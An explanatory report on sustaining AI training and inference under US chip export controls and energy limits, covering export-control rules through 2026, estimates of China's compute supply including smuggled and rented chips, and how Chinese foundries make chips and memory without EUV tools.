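# Sustaining AI training and inference under chip export restrictions and energy limits

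## What do chip controls and power limits actually restrict?

Building and running a large AI model requires specialised processors and electricity, which money alone cannot always buy. The United States has restricted exports of the fastest processors to China since October 2022, so Chinese companies can import them lawfully only in narrow cases. Many American and European companies can order those processors freely but struggle to find enough power for them. Both groups have kept large-scale AI work going by making chips with older machines, joining many weak chips together, redesigning models to need less computation, renting capacity in other countries and moving work to places with spare electricity. Which of these methods helps depends on whether a developer is short of chips or power.

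### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a large set of numbers, its parameters, that turn an input into an output. Nearly all the work consists of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, repeated trillions of times. An AI chip has thousands of arithmetic units that do this in parallel, and its peak speed is the rate it would reach if none of them ever stood idle. The H200, a chip from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. The older H100 has the same peak speed, and analysts express the peak speed of other chips as a number of H100s, or H100-equivalents (H100e).

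H100e figures don't account for memory, which often matters as much as arithmetic speed. The H200, for example, has faster memory than the H100 but still counts as one H100e. A model's parameters are stored in separate memory chips, and the processor can't use them until they arrive. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves from those chips to the processor. Chipmakers raise it by mounting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. The H200's stacks deliver 4.8 terabytes a second. If a model's parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the chip must read all of them for each word it writes, it can write at most 48 words a second for any one user, however fast its arithmetic.

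Links between chips matter for a similar reason. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes of memory, far less than the largest models need, so developers spread a model over many chips that exchange intermediate results at every step. Chips joined by the fastest links form a scale-up domain, and slower networks connect these domains. Delays in memory and links both lower utilisation, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that the model's useful calculations achieve.

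Training sets a model's parameters using data. The model makes predictions on a batch of text, then the software measures the errors, slightly adjusts every parameter to reduce them, and repeats the process. Thousands of chips may have to stay synchronized for weeks, so slow links between them hamper training especially. Pre-training is the long first stage, and post-training refines the model afterward.

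Inference, which means running the trained model to answer requests, has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. During decode, it generates the answer one word or word fragment at a time, and for each one it rereads the model's parameters and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results from all the text so far. Decode takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from memory, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory, such as the H20 that Nvidia designed for China, can therefore perform badly at training but well at decode.

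### Two formulas

For a group of identical chips, two products describe what a developer gets and what it consumes:

useful compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × hours

electricity = number of chips × watts per chip × PUE × hours

Watts per chip should include each chip's share of the server around it. Added up over a site, this gives the IT power, which is the electricity the computers draw. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total electricity, including cooling, divided by its IT power. For example, a site might have 5,000 chips that each peak at 1,000 trillion operations a second and draw 1,000 watts. At 40% utilisation and a PUE of 1.3, it would perform about 1.7 × 10²³ useful operations and use 156 megawatt-hours a day.

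Suppose the owner could add 5,000 older chips that each draw the same power as its current ones but run at half the speed. A chip-limited developer, one whose output is capped by the number of chips it can get, should add them. Its electricity use would double for only a 50% gain in useful compute, but that is better than having no extra chips. The same developer will also run its chips around the clock, keep old ones in service and spend engineers' time on utilisation, because these affect the terms of the first formula that it still controls.

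A power-limited developer should refuse. If its site can draw only 6.5 megawatts, the first 5,000 chips already use all of it, and every old chip it plugs in displaces a new one that does twice the work. Solving the second formula for the number of chips and putting the result into the first gives:

useful compute = site power × (peak speed ÷ watts per chip) × (utilisation ÷ PUE) × hours

A power-limited developer needs the most computing per watt, so it buys the newest, most efficient chips and retires working ones early. More efficient cooling also lets it run more chips on the same supply. Cutting PUE (total facility power divided by the power used by the computing equipment) from 1.3 to 1.1 makes room for 18% more. For a chip-limited developer, the same change only lowers the electricity bill. Higher utilisation helps both.

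Chinese developers are limited mostly by their supply of chips. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*, Pak's radio report from Beijing, the consultant Paul Triolo describes firms mixing older Nvidia chips with domestic ones, which China's chipmakers cannot produce fast enough to meet demand.

Electricity is the tighter limit mainly for developers with unrestricted access to chips. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and around Dublin, utilities have been unable to connect new sites as fast as companies want to build them, and developers may wait years for a connection. Which limit is tighter depends on the place and time, so one company can lack power at one site and chips at another.

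### How the United States defines a restricted chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that licenses exports, classifies processors by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the full definitions. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and the H200 has a TPP of 15,832. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with three-dimensional transistors.

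| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Exporting a chip in any of these rows to China requires a licence, unless its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, as with a gaming card, and its TPP is below 4,800. If TPP were the only limit, a seller could divide a powerful design into small chips that each fall below it, and the buyer could connect them. The density test prevents this because small, fast chips score high on it.

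The table also shows what a seller can still build for China. A data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 falls outside both categories if its density is below 3.2, which requires more than 750 square millimetres of silicon. This very large chip performs only about 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 15% of the H200's speed. But neither TPP nor density includes memory bandwidth or links, so the designer can give the chip fast memory, which can make it useful for decode.

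The Bureau controls HBM separately. Stacks sold on their own need a licence for export to China if they deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, but this rule does not cover memory already packaged with a processor. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, must presume that any logic chip made on the 16/14-nanometre process node or a finer one is a restricted data-centre chip. (A node is a generation of chip manufacturing, and finer nodes pack in more transistors.) A foundry can rebut the presumption if, for example, an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance, or an approved packaging company attests that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without the presumption, a Chinese company could design a powerful chip and have it made in Taiwan.

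### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. Their test included the speed of a chip's links, so a seller could comply by slowing the links without reducing the chip's computing speed. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau replaced link speed with performance density, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third parties. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original four-part definition with the two categories above.

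The next restriction, on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), published on 5 December 2024. It affects Chinese chipmakers more than companies that buy finished processors. These chipmakers already have to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines, and now they also need a supply of HBM.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the foundry presumption and the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. At the same time, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US controls, according to CNA's *Trump's new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei's secretive Ascend AI chips*. Huawei is the leading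 Chinese designer of AI chips.

Policy on Nvidia's sales to China reversed twice in 2025. In April the administration halted exports of the H20, although Nvidia had designed it to fit the published limits, and three months later it let them resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December, after meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

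The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that promise into a rule on 15 January. Until then officials refused such applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. They now weigh each one on its merits if the chip is already on sale in the United States and has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP ceiling is more than four times the level at which a chip needs a licence, and just above the 20,800 of AMD's MI325X. Applicants must also report link speed, memory capacity and peak power, which TPP leaves out.

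Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, and the exporter must certify that they will not delay American orders. A US laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exports to Chinese companies' sites outside China still face a presumption of refusal. Financial Express also reports a 25% tariff, which applies because the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

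The thresholds in the table still apply in December 2026. In November the Bureau formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, narrowed the ways foundries can rebut the presumption for Chinese designers, and restricted remote access, meaning the rental of computing power in data centres abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists all three changes but no change to the TPP or density limits.

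### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

An American licence alone does not get a chip into China. Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then, much of the resistance came from China. The Chinese government has pressed companies to buy domestic processors since 2025, and in 2026 it began requiring case-by-case import licences in addition to the American ones. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allows each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland.

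CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each by early November, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting import approval. Officials had reportedly told companies to use the imported chips for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. That division fits the hardware, since inference works better than training over weak connections between chips.

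The estimate of 600,000 chips in the stockpile comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would come to $4,000 each, roughly a tenth of the price per chip that CNA's figures for Chinese servers imply for a year earlier. Either most of the stockpile had not yet entered Nvidia's books as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that on 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason.

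Beijing also subsidises energy for data centres that install domestic chips, according to *Domestic substitution in AI chips* by MERICS, a German research institute on China. These chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. By the first formula, the policy is a reasonable trade for a country short of chips, because it uses electricity to get computation the country could not otherwise have. MERICS nonetheless calls the policy a "giant bet", because Chinese factories produce only a fraction of the chips that domestic buyers want.

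## How much computing power can Chinese developers still get, and from where?

Chinese companies run AI on foreign chips they bought legally, smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips they rent in other countries. No government publishes a reliable total. The fullest public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026), in which Aqib Zakaria estimated each source separately and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the leading chip designers have sold about 20 million H100e, so China had access to roughly 14% of that amount.

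| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true 90% range is probably narrower, because all four estimates would have to miss in the same direction for the total to reach either extreme. But the ranges don't account for mistakes in the method, and Zakaria claims to be right only to within an order of magnitude.

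### Chips bought legally

Sales by Nvidia and its American rival AMD are the best-documented part of the supply, because both companies publish accounts. Zakaria converts Epoch AI's sales estimates into H100e. Chinese customers bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s before the first controls in October 2022. Over the following year they bought 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, whose slower links kept them within the rules. They then bought about 1.5 million H20s before the administration halted sales in April 2025. Each H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, so together they add up to 224,000 H100e, which understates their value for inference.

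Licensed sales since then have been much smaller than the approvals. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the US government had approved only limited quantities of the H20. It calculated that the H200 would be almost six times as powerful. By November 2026 the United States had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. If all were H200s, they would about equal Zakaria's estimate for every AI chip that Chinese companies had ever made.

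Few H200s reached China. At about $40,000 a chip, Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would cover only about 60,000 of them. Zakaria's total excludes H200s, but deliveries on this scale would add only a few percent to it.

### Chips made in China

Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese chipmakers. Most of that comes from 650,000 Ascend 910C processors, and the rest from 600,000 of the older 910B. T-Head, the chip arm of the internet company Alibaba, had sold about 470,000 chips, but they were so slow that they amounted to only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, a specialist chip designer, follows with 44,000 H100e.

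These figures use the makers' published speeds, and Zakaria knows of no independent benchmark that confirms Huawei's, so the useful total may be lower. Manufacturing limits how fast that total can grow. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States.

### Smuggled chips

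Smuggling estimates combine uncertain guesses. For 2024, Zakaria uses the median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which gives a 90% range of 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, he built a simulation that drew a value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculated the total, and repeated this 200,000 times. The median was 312,000 H100e.

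The simulation's median was 240,000 until reports emerged of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Zakaria raised his lower bound in response, and the median rose by 30%. An estimate this sensitive to the latest discovery mostly reflects how much investigators have found, and they have presumably not found everything.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Zakaria's median estimate is lower, at a quarter of the chips inside China, and his upper bound is about half. The two estimates are therefore compatible, though neither narrows the range much.

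Smuggled chips include Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which is newer than the H200 and which China cannot buy legally. The B200, a Blackwell chip, does about 2.5 times the work of an H100. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled hardware, which may make large clusters harder to keep running. Industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times say Chinese companies have still built several large clusters with smuggled hardware, but that these fall far short of what training requires.

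### Chips rented abroad

Remote access is the largest item in Zakaria's table and the estimate he trusts least. He simulated it as he did smuggling, starting with known projects. The biggest is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, then applied a multiplier for unreported sites. The four largest American cloud companies would not tell him what share of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

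There is plenty of capacity to rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025, then subtracts chips owned by companies without a cloud business and chips reserved for leading American AI developers. This leaves about 9 million on the commercial market. Zakaria's median estimate implies that Chinese customers use about 11% of those, which is at least plausible.

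Chinese developers seem able to use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs. Zakaria doubts this because of the communication delay, but during training the chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside one site, and a delay of a fraction of a second between Beijing and Johor matters little to an engineer checking progress. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models. It thinks Chinese companies probably prefer that region to the United States because Washington can more easily collect intelligence at home.

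How much of China's computing power comes from abroad depends on the total it is divided by:

- ChinaTalk's April figures put the share at 36%.
- Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*.
- In November ChinaTalk published a new model in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which gives about a fifth. If it counts only computing power that can train the most advanced models, the share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100e.
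- The Institute for Progress projected in October that remote access would supply about a third by the end of 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

The Institute's underlying numbers show why a fifth and a third can both be right. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports them as 1 million H100e of remote access out of a total of 4.6 million in 2026 (22%), and 2.8 million out of 8.8 million in 2027 (32%). The 1 million is close to Zakaria's April figure, but the 2026 total is much larger than his total of 2.8 million. The November rule put a large part of the projected growth at stake, since rented chips would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e that China was due to add in 2027.

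### Checking the total from the demand side

In ChinaTalk's demand-side companion article, Nick Corvino calculated the total by estimating the work that Chinese AI systems do and how many chips it would take. He and Zakaria compared answers only after both had finished.

Corvino first estimates that inference would need about 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business customers account for the largest share, at 50,000. To get this figure, he started from OpenAI's rough disclosure of how many organisations use more than a trillion tokens a year (a token is a word or word fragment) and converted it into chips at 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. He then added guesses for other American providers and assumed that Chinese business demand is 40% of the American total. He allots 45,000 to surveillance, military and industrial systems, the figure he trusts least, and 30,000 to the recommendation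 systems that rank videos and products.

Casual users make up very little of his estimate. He assumes that 300 million of them use 1,000 tokens a day each and concludes that about 1,000 H100e could serve them all. At the conversion rate he uses for business customers, however, the same traffic would need nearly 16,000. The smaller figure holds only if casual users get models that are much smaller and need less compute. Using the larger figure would raise his inference total by about 6%.

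Chips that serve users sit idle at night and need spare capacity for busy periods, so Corvino assumed that they work 55% of the time. Training needed a separate calculation, because a cluster may run flat out for months and then stop. He started from the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model, raised this by half to allow for underreporting, and scaled it up to cover all the large and mid-sized developers. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip that is active for four months a year at 80% utilisation supplies 2,336 hours. His calculation then runs:

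inference chips = 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000

training chips = 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000

total stock = (431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The 0.20 in the last line is Corvino's estimate of how much of the whole fleet, including chips in transit, in reserve or in half-built clusters, is working at any moment. He based it on conversations and on the range that others commonly propose. The total depends on this assumption more than on any other. At 10% the total doubles to 5.6 million, and at 30% it falls to 1.9 million. Changing the 55% figure to 40% or 70%, the ends of the range he considers plausible, moves the total only to 3.6 million or 2.3 million.

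That last step also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 559,000 chips he divides by it already include idle ones. The working chips are the 237,000 serving users plus a yearly average of about 34,000 in training. Dividing their total by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million, half his published result. The match with Zakaria's 2.8 million is therefore weak evidence that either estimate is right.

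The work on demand is more useful for judging the trend. Corvino notes that global AI usage has grown about fivefold a year. If Chinese inference grew that fast through 2026, it would need 11 million H100e by the end of the year under his method, and 5 million even if it only doubled. The Institute for Progress's figure of 4.6 million would not cover either, although more efficient models can reduce the number of chips needed for a given amount of usage.

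### The November 2026 rule

Renting chips abroad had long seemed lawful for Chinese developers. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the wording left unclear whether renting out the chips' computing power counted. Officials had earlier advised that a cloud provider exports nothing, because it sends the user no hardware or software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to such services, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

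The Bureau tightened its position in stages. In May, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that a Chinese company also needs a licence for chips at its foreign sites. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August the Bureau was mapping how Chinese firms rent chips that other companies own. The Bureau released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later.

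Under the main provision, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know that it gives, or will give, significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the other embargoed countries, including Iran, North Korea and Belarus. The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A cluster that size would take about five months to match the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3, so the limit allows small-scale work but not training a leading model in 2026.

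The rule also covers customers who are not obviously Chinese, including foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a restricted country and intermediaries that pass the computing power on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule's introduction extends this to customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one site, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster. If a data centre will not provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of the prohibited use.

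The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre bought its chips for other customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau will review each application on its merits but has not said which factors it will weigh.

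To curb smuggling, a second provision requires a licence for any advanced chip sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because the Bureau considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their supplier reports each month what it shipped and to whom. A separate licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight. The Bureau warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules.

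The rule has two other gaps. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, needs no licence if the parties file a report. These systems make up about 13% of Corvino's estimate of inference demand. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there, although ChinaTalk expects the Bureau to address this.

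The Bureau's reading of the law may be open to challenge. It now says the 2023 controls already applied when a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites the earlier advice on cloud services and notes that the Bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers from Congress.

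### First effects

Lenders and suppliers reacted before the Bureau decided any applications. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, The Straits Times reports. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, according to Benjamin Ho, a strategist at Maybank Investment Banking Group. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China the same week, so Chinese companies lost access to new American chips at home just as it became harder to rent them abroad.

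Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably make the company's next Hunyuan models take longer to train. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned a day later that his company could scale back its long-term data-centre target. Alibaba was not short of money; Hürriyet Daily News reports that it had just increased its quarterly capital spending by 60% to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion).

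The rule did not cause every shortage that followed it. In mid-November, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving chips to training, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times. Demand was already exceeding supply, and another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had suspended new subscriptions in July and limited usage again in October. Ho expects start-ups like Moonshot to suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from larger rivals such as Alibaba and Tencent, which invested early in data centres inside China.

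Estimates of the long-term damage assume that the rule is enforced. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis, an AI infrastructure research firm, expects it to "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". ChinaTalk estimates that the rule would give the United States about six months of computing lead, but doubts that the Commerce Department will apply it strictly. The first test of enforcement is the February deadline. The threat of future export restrictions would matter to a data centre that already has its chips mainly when it needed to buy more, so some existing rentals could continue unless the Bureau goes further.

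## How are AI chips made without the most advanced machines?

Nvidia has halted its licensed shipments to China and the November rule threatens rentals abroad, so Chinese developers will have to rely more on processors from Chinese factories. Those factories can't buy the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon, so their chips are slower and more expensive. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) also currently limits how many chips they can finish.

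### Printing fine lines with older light

Factories build chips in layers on wafers, silicon discs 300 millimetres across. To print a layer, a factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and uses a scanner to project a pattern onto it through a mask. It then develops the film, etches the material that the film no longer covers, and strips off the remaining film. The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. The newest scanners, which only the Dutch company ASML sells, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chinese factories can't buy them, so they use deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners with a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

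The finest pitch (the distance from one line to the next) that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. For the best DUV scanners, the theoretical limit is:

smallest pitch = wavelength ÷ (2 × numerical aperture) = 193 ÷ (2 × 1.35) ≈ 71 nanometres

SMIC, China's leading foundry, goes far below that. Its newest process, N+3, has wires only 32.5 nanometres apart, as Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found when they took apart a Huawei phone processor. Splitting the 71-nanometre pitch in two would give about 36 nanometres, which is still too coarse, so SMIC has to split it in four. The usual method, called self-aligned multi-patterning, works like this:

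1. The factory prints ridges 130 nanometres apart, which a DUV scanner can do in one exposure.
2. It deposits a thin, even film over the ridges, including their sides.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the tops of the ridges and the floor between them but leaves it on the sides.
4. It removes the ridges. Each one leaves two thin walls, so the walls stand 65 nanometres apart.
5. It treats the walls as new ridges and repeats steps 2 to 4, which brings the pitch down to 32.5 nanometres.
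6. It uses further exposures to cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Making advanced chips without EUV takes more time on expensive machines. *The Fab visualizations*, an online book on chipmaking, cites industry estimates that 7-nanometre logic needs about nine exposures with EUV and 30 to 34 with DUV. Each exposure repeats the coating, developing, etching and stripping, so the same scanners produce fewer wafers. Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí* estimates that SMIC's tightest steps take at least four times as long per wafer.

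Yield, the share of chips that work, also falls with each exposure, because dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a transistor. If each exposure had a 0.5% chance of spoiling a chip, 96% of chips would survive nine exposures, but only 84% would survive 34.

Using multiple exposures is uneconomic for a factory that has to compete with EUV on cost. An industry official told The Korea Herald, in *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, that the economics "simply don't work". SMIC is under less pressure to compete on cost because it has customers who can't buy from its rivals, and the Chinese state helps to cover its losses (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*).

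Multi-patterning has not closed the gap in transistor density. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while N3P, the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest generation of chips, Rubin, fits about 224 million. N+3's wires are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's most advanced process, but Ahmad and Wagner call that comparison incomplete because density also depends on the size of the transistors beneath the wires. TechInsights, a firm that dissects chips, concludes in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 is well short of commercial 5-nanometre processes. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, writes that N+3 is as dense as TSMC's older N6, and slower and less efficient than modern processes.

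Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead over SMIC until 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise transistor density by about 20%, to 137 million per square millimetre. TSMC is due to move to a much denser process, A16, by 2028.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

A designer can make up for low density by using more silicon, but a larger die (a single piece of silicon cut from the wafer) is more likely to contain a defect. A common estimate of yield is:

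Y = exp(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two compute dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. With an illustrative D of 0.2, and ignoring the incomplete dies at the wafer's edge, the two designs compare as follows:

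| Die area | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies | Two-die chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 26% | 106 | 28 | 14 |
| 400 mm² | 45% | 177 | 79 | 40 |

The smaller die gives nearly three times as many chips per wafer and 70% more working silicon in total. The benefit shrinks as a factory gets better at a process. With half as many defects, the larger die would yield 51% and the smaller 67%, and the gain in working silicon would fall to 30%. Factories can also sell some flawed dies with the faulty parts switched off, which the formula doesn't include.

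Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably did this because of yield. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whose yields on 7-nanometre chips were about 90% in mid-2025, compared with less than 50% at SMIC, according to Blablová and Rahman. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of the export controls, and predicted that the stock would run out by mid-2026. SMIC has to make most of the 950's dies, so Huawei has had to design around SMIC's defects.

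### The memory shortage

Chinese chip designers have so far relied on foreign HBM. The December 2024 controls were announced four weeks before companies had to comply, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the interval, according to Patel and colleagues. They put the total stockpile at 13 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates what remained for Huawei at the start of 2026 by assuming that it received 80% of the stockpile and that 80% of chips survive packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. The 910B uses four stacks and the 910C uses eight:

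Huawei's share = 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

used for 910Bs = 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million

used for 910Cs = 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million

remaining = 2.8 million stacks, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026. China's own production has started late. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary memory chips, had planned to mass-produce HBM3 in the first half of 2026. Foreign makers have already moved two generations past HBM3. In April, CXMT was still ordering only enough materials for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *중 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. By September, it had begun trial production of the next version, HBM3E, and Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing it for products that could arrive in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

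Only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader, according to sources cited in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. HBM is hard to make because a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If all losses came from faulty layers in eight-layer stacks, SK Hynix's yield would mean that 96% of its layers are good, and a 25% yield at CXMT would mean that 84% are. Under the same assumption, raising CXMT's layer yield to 90% would lift its stack yield to 43%, so modest improvements could increase supply quickly. But in November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume.

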